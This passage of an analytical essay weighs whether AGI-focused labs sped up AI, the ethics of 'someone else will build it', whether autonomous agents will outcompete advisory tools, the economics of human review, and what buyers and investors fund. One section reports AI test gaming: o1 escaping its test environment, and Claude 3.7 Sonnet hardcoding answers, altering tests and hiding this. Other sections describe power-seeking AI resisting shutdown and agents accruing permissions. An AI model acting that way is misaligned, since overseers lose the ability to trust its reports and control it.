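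But Drago's evidence doesn't support his "decades." He points out that experts now expect AGI far sooner than they did in 2020, but people can revise a forecast because they have learned something. A passenger who learns that her train arrives at five, not nine, hasn't made it go faster. Experts may have learned in 2020 that AGI was closer than they thought, no matter who had trained GPT-3.

### How many years the believers gained

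*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines a history in which nobody founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and other companies carried on with deep learning for ordinary commercial reasons. Cloud companies sell small language models for customer service and procurement. The models spread through back offices in 2025 without much publicity, and nobody calls them general. Eventually somebody notices that larger models work much better. Chips are cheap and plentiful by then, so the companies scale up quickly, and by 2027 they have mostly caught up with an aggressive forecast for our own world. The essay says plainly that none of this is evidence, but it describes a plausible way that a late start could lead to a smaller delay at the end.

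The falling cost of training helps limit how long the delay could have been. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B two years later, a sevenfold fall. At that rate, a GPT-3-sized run would have cost about $90,000 by 2025. Part of the fall came from chips designed for AI and from software that others released after GPT-3, so costs would have dropped more slowly without the believers. But even if the sevenfold fall had taken four years, the run would have cost only about $1 million in 2025. Hundreds of companies could have paid for that out of curiosity, and some of their engineers would have read the Baidu paper.

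Without the people who sought AGI, a model like GPT-3 would probably have arrived one to five years later, with two or three years the best single guess. A delay of less than a year seems unlikely because Rethink Priorities' estimate of six months is for a scenario that removes two papers but keeps DeepMind and GPT-2. The delay to today's most capable models could be shorter, if latecomers had caught up using cheaper chips, or longer, if investors who didn't believe in AGI had refused to pay for the largest training runs.

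All of this is judgement, and it depends heavily on how soon somebody at Google, Microsoft or Baidu would have become convinced about scaling. A single stubborn researcher might have hastened or delayed that. An estimate of six months or of eight years wouldn't be unreasonable. It is much harder to defend the view that these communities made no difference, or that nobody would have built large language models without them.

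### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

Barnett and colleagues say that the only alternative to hastening automation is to "wait for others to initiate it in our absence". This is an argument from replaceability. The argument is that an engineer does nothing wrong by producing a result that others would produce anyway.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because another scientist would do it otherwise. Glover discusses Alexander Solzhenitsyn's answer, that a lie may come into the world but not through him, but he is mainly interested in what follows if we judge acts by their consequences. On that view, the scientist has a real excuse if his replacement would do exactly the same work with the same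 effects. This is seldom true, because a refusal can influence other people and small effects can add up.

Glover also answers a related excuse, that one person's share is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit says he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover argues that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm, even if nobody could detect that share. Likewise, an engineer who is one of a thousand on a project can't escape responsibility merely because her absence would make little noticeable difference.

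Suppose that a laboratory will build a superintelligence in January 2030, and that if it withdraws, an equally careful rival will build one in July. The laboratory is replaceable in the sense that superintelligence arrives without it, but its withdrawal gives the world six more months to prepare. If safety research in that time reduces the chance that the system kills everyone from 10% to 9%, the delay saves about 82 million lives on average, given a population of 8.2 billion.

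Barnett and colleagues would emphasise that people would die during a delay, since they expect full automation to bring cures that greatly extend people's lives. About 60 million people die each year, so even if the superintelligence ended all death on the day it arrived, a six-month delay would mean about 30 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. The laboratory might reasonably doubt that six months would lower the risk that much, but the argument that someone else will build it doesn't settle whether to delay, because the calculation already includes that assumption.

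The argument becomes much stronger if the rival is more reckless. If the rival's system would have a 15% chance of killing everyone, withdrawing would be justified only if six months of safety research cut the risk by more than five percentage points. OpenAI's founders reasoned this way about Google. But this reasoning requires evidence about both the rival's character and one's own, and most people tend to judge themselves favorably.

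Whether a laboratory is replaceable also depends on who else withdraws. Suppose five laboratories would be able to build superintelligence at six-month intervals, the first in January 2030 and the last in January 2032. The arrival date does not change if only the third withdraws, but it moves back six months if only the first does and two years if the first four all do. The second, third and fourth could each have truthfully said that withdrawing alone would make no difference.

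A laboratory whose rivals match each of its results within six months may underestimate how much its withdrawal would delay the next one. It may expect a delay of six months, but if the rivals were copying its results, they might take years to get there on their own.

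## Whether autonomous agents must outcompete tools

If one laboratory withdraws and a rival builds very capable AI in its place, the rival must still decide whether that AI will advise people or act for them. Barnett and colleagues think market competition will force the rival to build AI that acts, because agents will provide "immense utility that mere AI tools cannot". If they are right, developers could build AI that only gives advice, such as Bengio's Scientist AI, but it would lose its customers to AI that acts.

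### Google Maps as a model for AGI

People have argued about this since 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Yudkowsky's MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. One of his complaints, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute neglected the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the driver can take or ignore.

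Karnofsky thought that nearly all software could work as a tool. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a later reply by Gwern Branwen, quotes a passage in which Karnofsky divides a program's work into two steps. The program calculates which action would best achieve some result, and then it either describes that action to a person or carries it out. Because programmers can usually separate these steps, he thought they could build an AGI that describes the best action but never carries it out. He expected such a system to be extraordinarily useful, far safer than an agent, and the likely form of AGI.

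In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky answered that most software already acts without asking. A computer reallocates its memory without requesting permission, and a car applies stability control in a skid without first suggesting it to the driver. He argued that people overestimate how often software asks because they notice the programs that interact with them, and that getting human advice usually takes too much effort or improves the result too little to be worthwhile.

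He also doubted that human approval of an AI's recommendations would mean much. If Deep Blue, the chess computer, recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can check by hand how the protein will fold. Developers could require explanations that people understand, but a program selected for how people respond to its explanations might learn to persuade instead of inform.

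Yudkowsky was right that autonomous software is ordinary. But stability control, one of his examples, only applies the brakes briefly and does not set the car's route. His examples show that people readily let software act within narrow limits, which is quite different from letting one system act across a whole business.

### How much a reviewer slows things down

Branwen argues that agents will beat tools both at acting and at learning. The case about acting rests largely on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster:

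overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the original time that a person's part takes, and s is how many times faster AI does the rest. Suppose a job takes ten hours, one of which is a person's review, so h is 0.1:

| AI does the other nine hours' work | Whole job takes | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times faster | 4 hours | 2.5 times |
| 9 times faster | 2 hours | 5 times |
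| 100 times faster | 1 hour 5 minutes | 9.2 times |
| Instantly | 1 hour | 10 times |

If a job takes ten hours and one of them is human review, a better tool can make the job at most ten times faster unless the review also gets shorter. Branwen gives the example of a high-frequency trading firm. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, even a perfect algorithm can only double the firm's speed, and competitors without an overseer will take its trades.

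In most work, a delay of a few hours matters less. Amdahl's law also limits what a firm gains by removing people from a slow process. If a drug takes ten years to develop and human decisions take up one week of that, automating those decisions saves 0.2% of the time. Firms can also have several people check different jobs at once, which lets them finish more jobs, though each one takes just as long. If a review takes an hour but only one job in ten is checked, the average review time falls to six minutes per job, and jobs that used to take ten hours can go up to 100 times faster on average.

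A human reviewer may also make the work worse. In "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players did well by picking among the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, Branwen reports, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

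Chess is an unusually favourable case for removing people, because the rules are fixed and the computer can see everything relevant, while a lawyer reviewing a contract may know that the client is about to sell the business when nobody has told the AI. Branwen's other example, that human error now causes most airline accidents, is weaker. Accident reports don't list the crashes that pilots prevented, so we can't tell from them whether pilots made flying safer overall.

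### How much an unreviewed mistake costs

Dropping a review saves time and money but lets mistakes through. Let c be the cost of a review, q the share of jobs in which it catches a serious error, and L the average cost of such an error. Dropping the review pays only if

q × L < c, or L < c / q

If a review costs $50 and catches a serious error in 2% of jobs, the firm pays $2,500 for each error caught and should keep the review unless the average error costs less. An agent that puts the wrong background on a product photo costs the firm a few dollars, and someone can fix it the next day, but one that wires a supplier's payment to a fraudster may cost it $100,000. Agents should therefore outcompete tools first where errors are cheap and reversible, which is also where Yudkowsky found software acting without permission.

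The threshold rises as agents improve. If a $50 review catches an error in only 0.1% of jobs, the firm spends $50,000 for each error caught. Delay also raises the threshold. If waiting for the reviewer costs the firm another $150 a job, each review costs $200 in total, and the original threshold goes from $2,500 to $10,000. Firms will therefore leave more jobs unreviewed as agents improve and rivals get faster.

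The calculation can mislead a firm in several ways. Suppose that 2% of jobs contain an error, and that 999 out of 1,000 errors cost $100 and the other costs $10 million. The average error then costs about $10,100, so the $50 review is well worth paying for. But the $10 million error occurs only about once in 50,000 jobs, and a firm that has done 10,000 jobs has probably never had one. Its records would then show an average cost of $100 per error, which makes the review look like a waste of money.

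The firm may also count only its own losses. If the average error costs $5,000 but customers bear $3,000 of it, the firm saves money by dropping a review that prevents total losses worth twice what the review costs. A court or regulator could reverse that decision without banning agents by making the firm pay for the whole loss.

### Learning by acting

Branwen considers his argument about learning the more important one, because it implies that a tool will be less intelligent as well as slower. A system that can choose its own data learns more from each example. Suppose an engineer wants to know at what temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees a part fails. If she tests at random temperatures, she needs about a thousand tests to find the answer to within a degree. If she always tests the middle of the remaining range, she needs ten, because each test halves the range. In the theoretical results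 Branwen cites, the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε for random data and only with log(1/ε) for chosen data, where ε is the remaining error.

He finds the same advantage throughout AI. Programs do better if they can choose which parts of an input to examine closely, how long to work on a hard problem, and which network design to try next. AlphaGo began by learning to predict the moves of human Go players. It became superhuman only when it played against itself and explored positions that weren't in the human games.

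This is good evidence that acting helps a system learn. But Branwen counts very small choices as actions. A program that selects the next temperature to test has no purpose beyond finding the failure point, and AlphaGo's actions were all moves in a board game. The system that learns also needn't be the one people use, as with Drexler's self-driving cars. A Go player can use a tool that learned the game as an agent.

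Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that, with enough data, the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can always restrict itself to giving advice. The proof assumes that the agent will hold back whenever its owner would want it to. A financial adviser with the power to trade from a client's account could still choose only to give advice, but many investors refuse to grant that power because they don't trust an adviser to use it only when it helps them.

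The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but he thinks the best way to turn computation into intelligence is to train a model to predict fixed data. He estimates that 99.9% of the computation behind a chatbot of GPT-3.5's generation went into a predictor that isn't an agent. A light additional layer then made it useful in conversation.

That figure is out of date, because reasoning models also learn from rewards for solutions that work, so less of their ability comes from prediction alone. Barak's reply is still a good reason to doubt that tools must be much less intelligent than agents. But it doesn't help anyone who hopes to keep AI as a tool, because if most of the ability is already in the predictor, turning a good tool into an agent takes little extra work.

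### Agents that nobody meant to build

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher influenced by Branwen's essay, goes further and argues that once human-level agents exist, they will be able to beat people using tools in every important competition, including those for money, power and knowledge. He finds it very implausible that tools could do the same work better and more cheaply.

Kokotajlo may be right that unsupervised agents would outcompete tools, but that comparison leaves out a person directing several agents, each with a limited assignment. This arrangement can provide much of an unsupervised agent's speed without giving any agent control of the whole task. To establish that unsupervised agents must win, he would have to show that they outcompete this arrangement too.

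He also expects some kinds of training to produce agents even when developers aren't trying to. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also argues that AI tends to behave more like an agent as developers train it to be more effective. During a test, OpenAI's o1 broke out of its environment to fix a broken part of the test. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers directly or by altering the tests, and users reported that it hid what it had done.

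Nobody asked for this behaviour, so developers can't make a system an obedient tool just by calling it one. However, each system was still trying to complete a task somebody had set. These cases are better evidence that bounded agents will be unreliable than that they will develop their own goals across many domains.

Hidden shortcuts also give the firm less reason to pay for review, even though the work is no safer. If the reviewer can no longer see half of an agent's serious errors, the $50 review catches errors in 1% of jobs instead of 2%, and each one caught costs $5,000 instead of $2,500.

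People may also turn a tool into an agent because it advises them to. *Tools want to become agents* points out that anyone who asks an AI for the best plan has the AI itself as an unusually effective resource. If a company asks how to cut the cost of 500 business trips a year, the honest answer may be to let the AI book them. The company can refuse, but it will know how much more it will pay if it does.

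### Replacing the worker

Barnett and colleagues care more about how many people a job takes than how fast each job gets done. They compare two ways to clean rooms. A company can give a cleaner better equipment, such as a vacuum or a robotic arm, but it still needs a person in every room. Or it can build a robot that cleans a room alone, so a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once with no human workers. They think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job.

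The comparison is fair if the robots are cheap and reliable enough, but it leaves out an option between the two. One person could supervise 50 robots from an office, deciding which rooms they clean and helping when one gets stuck. A thousand robots would then need 20 people, so the company would already have saved 98% of the labour. Removing the supervisors would save the last 2%, and whether that pays depends on what a stuck or misbehaving robot would cost without them.

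A robot that cleans its assigned hotel rooms without supervision is still far from a unified agent, because it has no goals beyond that task. Barnett and colleagues make a strong argument that employers will want to replace workers, but most of the workers they want to replace do assigned work, which employers can also assign to machines.

### RAND's attempt to put a number on it

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, tries to estimate how much an economy would lose by keeping AI as a tool. His report for RAND, an American policy research organisation, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes researchers more productive, but people still do all the work. In "Agent World", AI can also replace workers and researchers, and the number of agents grows with the amount of computing hardware. Total output, Y, follows these equations:

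Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers, N is the number of agents, and ω is how many workers each agent is worth. If agents doubled the effective workforce while capital and technology stayed the same, output would rise by 57%. Agents also do research, which raises A, although new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

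Many of the values the model needs are unknown, so Sytsma ran it 1,000 times with different ones. For example, he let an agent be worth from 1 to 10 workers in production and from 1 to 20 in research, and let investment in computing vary from 0.3% to 10% of GDP.

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

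Agent World grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, with a median advantage of 2.6 points. Tool World grows faster in about 2% of runs, by around 0.1 points, when agents are inefficient and computing is scarce.

Sytsma is inconsistent about how large the gap becomes. At different points he says that Agent World's economy is three times, about 3.6 times and nearly four times as large as Tool World's by 2045. All of these are much larger than the average growth rates would produce if they held steady:

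(1.058 / 1.020)^20 ≈ 2.1

The higher figures come from averages that include runs in which Agent World grows explosively. Suppose there were only two runs, one in which agents added nothing and one in which they added 7.6 points a year. The mean advantage would still be 3.8 points, but Agent World would end up no larger in one run and 4.2 times as large in the other, an average of 2.6 times. In some of Sytsma's runs it ends up several orders of magnitude larger. At the median growth rates it would be about 1.7 times as large, which is a better guide to a typical run.

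Much of the result also follows from how Sytsma set up the comparison. He acknowledges that Agent World's lead is unsurprising, because he defines Tool World as an economy limited by the size of the human population. A tool that let one accountant do the work of five would greatly raise output in reality, but in Tool World AI contributes only through research, and even there it can raise a researcher's output by at most 90%. The results depend most on how many agents a given amount of computing can support, a number that Sytsma draws from a thousandfold range and calls highly speculative.

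He also assumes that agents are safe, that they do what people want, and that the economy adjusts to them without disruption. He calculates that staying with tools until 2045 would be justified if the added safety were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP, or 2.4 to 7.7 times if the difference in growth continues afterwards. He considers the lower range relatively modest. A society that valued avoiding a catastrophe at 100 years of output should prefer tools until 2045 if they cut the risk by at least 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. So even a model favorable to agents doesn't show that a society must choose them, though a company that gains from agents and bears little of the risk may choose differently.

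Sytsma describes Agent World's systems as fully autonomous, but his equations include only how much work they do. A million supervised agents would therefore add as much to output as a million copies of a unified agent. If every human worker supervised 50 agents, each doing one worker's work, the effective workforce would be 50 times larger and output about 13 times larger, even before any new capital investment. That is far more than the average gap in Sytsma's simulations, and a person would still be in charge of every agent. Running that many agents would take an enormous amount of computing, whether or not people supervised them.

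### From useful agents to a unified agent

The best-known estimate of the incentive to build agents also covers much more than unified agents. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand what they could gain from more power, for instance by getting extra computing or preventing people from switching them off. Carlsmith estimated about a 65% chance that such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070 and, if they were, about an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build them.

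His reasons for doubt were that many tasks, such as translation, don't seem to need this kind of planning, that specialised systems may do better, and that the danger might put developers off. On the other side, planning is useful for many tasks, it may be the most efficient way to get certain abilities with existing methods, and it may emerge as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. Developers' enthusiasm for AI agents since 2021 makes 80% look reasonable, or even a little low.

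But a planner in Carlsmith's sense can consist of many parts that aren't planners themselves, and it may have an objective only while somebody has given it a task. An agent that designs one bridge and then stops could qualify, if it were capable enough and understood what more power would let it do. So the chance of strong incentives to build a superintelligent unified agent with lasting goals can't be higher than his 80%, and it may be much lower.

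*AGI isn't just a technology* shows how easily people conflate different degrees of agency. It argues that humanity is unlikely to stop short of "fully agentic" AI, because agents are desirable and "can actually do things". Yet it also describes agency as a spectrum, on which a chess program has a little and people have a great deal. A customer who wants something done can often get it from a system somewhere in the middle.

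Letting a system choose its own projects is also a different commercial decision from letting it finish a routine job alone. Suppose a company's directors spend $50,000 worth of time reviewing each major decision and prevent a serious mistake in 2% of them. Their review is worth keeping if the average mistake would cost more than $2.5 million. Buying the wrong company could easily cost more than that. An AI can propose new tasks and leave the directors to approve them. The company would then still have software that discovers new tasks that need doing, which Bostrom, in a passage that Branwen quotes, saw as a great advantage.

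The directors' position gets weaker if the work below them speeds up. Suppose they take a month to choose each project and the project then takes a year. If agents cut the year to a day, the directors account for nearly all of the delay, and a rival without them could work about 31 times faster. The directors could respond by approving a whole programme of projects at once, with a budget and a review date, but that may not be fast enough in a cyberattack or a war. Branwen notes that American military leaders long insisted that a person would always decide whether to kill, but that by 2019 Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. The incentive for a unified agent is therefore probably strongest in a fast conflict between rivals who don't trust each other, and much weaker in ordinary business.

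A company could also end up with a unified agent without deciding to have one. It might let its sales agent in Germany issue refunds of up to €100, then keep notes on every customer, then adjust prices, and later sign contracts and start campaigns. Each permission could seem justified on cost, because any mistake it allowed would be cheap. Together, they would let the agent promise thousands of customers a price at which the company loses money, and a manager who approved them one at a time might never have asked whether that risk was worth taking.

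## What buyers and investors have paid for

The company in that example gave its sales agent one power at a time, because each seemed to save money. Real companies now make similar decisions, and their spending gives some evidence of what they want. They could be buying three different things. A small publisher might want one general model that translates a blurb, checks a contract and suggests a title, instead of buying a separate program for each. It might want an agent that prepares royalty statements every spring. Or it might want a superintelligence that runs the publishing house without human approval. A publisher that buys either of the first two hasn't asked for a superintelligence, though the income from its purchase can pay for research towards one.

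### One model for many jobs

In the largest study of how people use a general model, *How People Use ChatGPT*, economists at OpenAI and David Deming of Harvard used an automated system to sort conversations by topic (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 80% of the conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing, and only a small share were about programming. They conclude that ChatGPT creates economic value through decision support, so people mostly use it as an AI tool.

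OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* draws on 1.5 million conversations, from a time when 700 million people used ChatGPT every week. But the study covers only consumer plans, including free ones, so it shows what people find useful more than what they will pay for. It also stops in July 2025, before many companies were using agents widely.

More recent figures come from Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted what people got from their conversations into more than 30 categories. Explanations were the largest, at only 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15%. Use had also been growing more varied. In the March edition, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) reported that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations on its chat site in February, down from 24% three months earlier.

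Specialised language models have had trouble competing with general-purpose ones. In 2023 Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained partly on its own financial archive. Later that year Li, Chan and colleagues, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, found that GPT-4 did better than BloombergGPT on most of the financial tests they compared, though OpenAI hadn't built it for finance. GPT-4 was also a much more expensive model, so its advantage may reflect scale as much as generality.

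Prospect's *AI's biggest secret* (2025), an essay that argues for specialised models, has a better example in AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A chatbot can't replace it. Specialised models seem to remain competitive where the problem isn't mainly one of language. The essay also claims that general models had produced little of use to business beyond coding. That was debatable in June 2025, and companies have bought a great deal more since.

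Some buyers use general models to make specialised products. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents. This is close to Drexler's picture of services developed on request. The customer pays for a general model and uses it to build a narrow program, such as one that matches invoices to orders.

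### How much people delegate

Anthropic's reports are also the most detailed public record of how much work people hand over to AI. Anthropic counts a conversation as automated if the user gives an instruction and leaves Claude to carry it out, or only sends back corrections. It counts a conversation as collaborative if the user works through the task with Claude, learns from it or has it check something.

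Delegation rose quickly at first. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that the share of conversations in which users simply gave instructions rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. By then, automated use had overtaken collaborative use on Anthropic's chat site, by about 49% to 47%. But in November 2025 Anthropic found that collaborative use led again, by 52% to 45%. The collaborative share was 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

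These percentages are weaker evidence about agents than they seem. "Translate this document" counts as automated, but a person who reads the translation and decides what to do with it is using Claude as a tool, not as an agent. The chat figures also leave out some of the growth in delegation, because programmers have been moving from collaborative chats to more automated use through the API, the interface companies use to build Claude into their own software.

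Companies delegate more than individuals do. In 2025 Anthropic classified 77% of business use through the API as automated, compared with about 50% on its chat site. The API share fell sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows were classified. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into many small requests, and each counts separately. So the fall isn't good evidence that companies were taking work back from AI.

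People who wanted a blog post from Claude typically went through 13 rounds of conversation in an ordinary chat, but needed only one prompt in Claude Code. Across all kinds of output, Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat, on a scale from 1 to 5. About two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more of the same tasks. When both products ran on the same class of model, a gap of 0.26 points remained. This suggests that a product's design affects how much autonomy customers grant, even when the AI's abilities don't change, though people who choose Claude Code may simply like delegating.

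Customers pay for such agents. When Anthropic announced a funding round in February 2026, it reported annualised revenue of $14 billion, including more than $2.5 billion from Claude Code, which had become generally available nine months earlier. The Claude Code figure excludes what other companies paid to run their own coding agents on Claude. Software is also an easy place to start, because programmers can test an agent's work before anyone relies on it.

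### What companies have got for their money

McKinsey's survey gives the broadest picture of corporate buying. According to Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA*, 1,719 people in 97 countries answered it in May and early June 2026. Among those at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their company was scaling agents (had gone beyond trials in at least one part of the business), up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* reports that 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about 20% for agents.

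Although 80% of respondents thought AI had made them more productive, only 37% reported any positive effect on their organisation's earnings, essentially the same share as in 2025. Even an increase of a few dollars would count, so most companies were spending money on AI without a return they could identify. The 37% figure doesn't measure the size of the gains, so those companies could be earning much more from AI than a year before. All the answers are self-reported, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI.

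Diario TI also describes a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, based on almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of their firms used AI, yet 89% reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years. Because agents did not work well for much of that period, the paper is a poor guide to what they will do, but it suggests that companies can take a long time to benefit from a new tool.

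Software development shows one reason for the delay. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Some of the extra code may have improved the products or lead to later releases. But somebody still has to decide what to build, check it and find people who want it, and a coding agent speeds up only part of that work.

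*Working with AI* (2026), by Anthropic's economists, found the same problem in other industries. It draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The sample was varied but not representative, and it left out companies that had tried Claude and dropped it. Inc. Russia reports that, of about 300 uses of AI, 55% raised output or quality and 19% had no tangible effect so far. In 5% of cases, checking the AI's work took up all the time it had saved. Interviewees mentioned the volume of material to check 49 times, more than any other obstacle, and regulators four times.

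Interviewees said they used AI mainly to get more done. Only two companies said AI had eliminated a role entirely and put someone out of work, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. But about two thirds had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and nine had cut work done by contractors. This supports Barnett and colleagues' view that employers will pay to replace labour, though employees still had to check much of what the AI produced.

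### What workers want

Employees don't usually buy the AI they use at work, but they can make a purchase succeed or fail. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), Stanford researchers asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 of their own tasks. The workers favoured automating 46% of the tasks, most often to free time for more valuable work. In 47 of the occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. The survey took place in early 2025 and covered computer work, so it reveals little about nurses or builders, or about people who have since used capable agents for a year.

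Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, linked their answers to their use of Claude in May and June 2026, and found a similar mixture. Over half hoped that in ten years an economy with AI would offer meaningful work in collaboration with AI or new kinds of job, and just over half wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of work. The sample was far from typical, since about 30% worked in computing or mathematics and only 12% were women. They were also keen users, who might be expected to want more automation than most people.

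A worker who likes handing over expense claims to AI may resist handing over work that requires judgement. At one company in *Working with AI*, managers hoped to avoid 90% of their planned hiring for processing applications, but employees kept spending more than ten minutes checking some applications when two would have been enough. At another company, staff resistance led managers to abandon an agent they had already introduced. In a competitive market, such companies may lose business to firms whose staff are more willing to hand work over. However, the experienced employees who resist may know about errors their managers have overlooked.

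### Whether anyone is buying a superintelligence

Nobody could buy a superintelligence in 2026, so the lack of sales doesn't prove a lack of demand. Customers weren't asking for smartphones in 1995, but they later bought them. The best available evidence of demand for superintelligence is what people look for in the agents they can buy.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, treat demand for AI agents as derived demand, meaning that people want an agent only for what it gets them, such as a good gas grill for less money or effort. Agents can also make some tasks worthwhile for the first time, such as getting quotes from 50 plumbers for a small repair. Shahidi and colleagues expect buyers to want the same qualities as in a human agent: ability, knowledge of their preferences, and faithfulness to them. They set superintelligence aside, and think it unclear how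 much people will pay even for ordinary agents.

On their account, customers have plenty of reason to buy a more capable agent, but less reason to buy one with its own goals. A homeowner who wants a sink repaired benefits from an agent that is better at finding plumbers. If the agent decides that she should sell the house, it has become less faithful to her request, however good its reasons. The argument is weaker when the customer's own goal is open-ended. An investor who wants as much money as possible might let an agent decide what to trade, whom to hire and which companies to start.

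Finance is a good place to look for early buyers of unified agents. Anthropic reports that automated trading and market operations at least doubled their share of API use between November 2025 and February 2026. But the tasks it lists are monitoring markets, proposing investments and keeping traders informed. These agents work with little supervision on jobs that people have defined, and much of their output goes to a person who decides whether to trade.

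Buyers have shown that they want general models and, increasingly, agents that finish assigned work. There is little direct evidence that they want an agent with open-ended goals. Investors, rather than buyers, have funded the pursuit of superintelligence.

### Who pays for the frontier

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta announced plans with their first-quarter earnings to spend about $725 billion in total on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI and cloud computing. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts this 77% above the previous year's $410 billion. Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported in July that Amazon had since raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

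Revenue at the two largest AI laboratories is much smaller, and the most recent figures are less reliable:

| | Amount | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending planned by the four firms for 2026 | About $725 billion, later raised | The companies |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | Over $20 billion | Its chief financial officer |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, September 2026 | Near $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
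| Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | One unnamed source |

The OpenAI figures come from Sherwood News and Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), and Anthropic's come from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so neither company had earned that much in a year. The two annualised figures total about $135 billion, less than a fifth of the planned capital spending.

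This comparison makes the gap look worse than it is, because a data centre earns money for years and also runs ordinary cloud services, search and advertising. Suppose the whole $725 billion has to earn a 10% annual return, and that electricity, staff and other running costs take half of the revenue. If the equipment lasts six years, it must bring in about $333 billion a year. If rapid improvements in chips make it worthless after three, it must bring in about $583 billion. That covers only one year's spending, and the companies intend to keep building. If the laboratories' combined revenue tripled again, to about $405 billion, it would be enough in the first case and not in the second. (Some of the revenue also never reaches the four firms.)

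The spending could be ordinary investment ahead of demand. Clubic's *'It surprised us'* (2026) reports Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic had planned its capacity for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. That means they roughly tripled in three months. A company growing that fast needs more data centres whether or not it believes in superintelligence. Most of the $725 billion comes from companies that were very profitable before ChatGPT and can use spare computing power in their other businesses.

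Some investors have also bet on AGI. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money, a limit that matters only if someone expects extraordinary profits. It later warned investors on its website to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. OpenAI now looks more like a normal, very expensive company. It is seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed in September. That valuation is about 20 times its reported annualised revenue, which investors could justify by expecting fast growth, without assuming that OpenAI will build a superintelligence.

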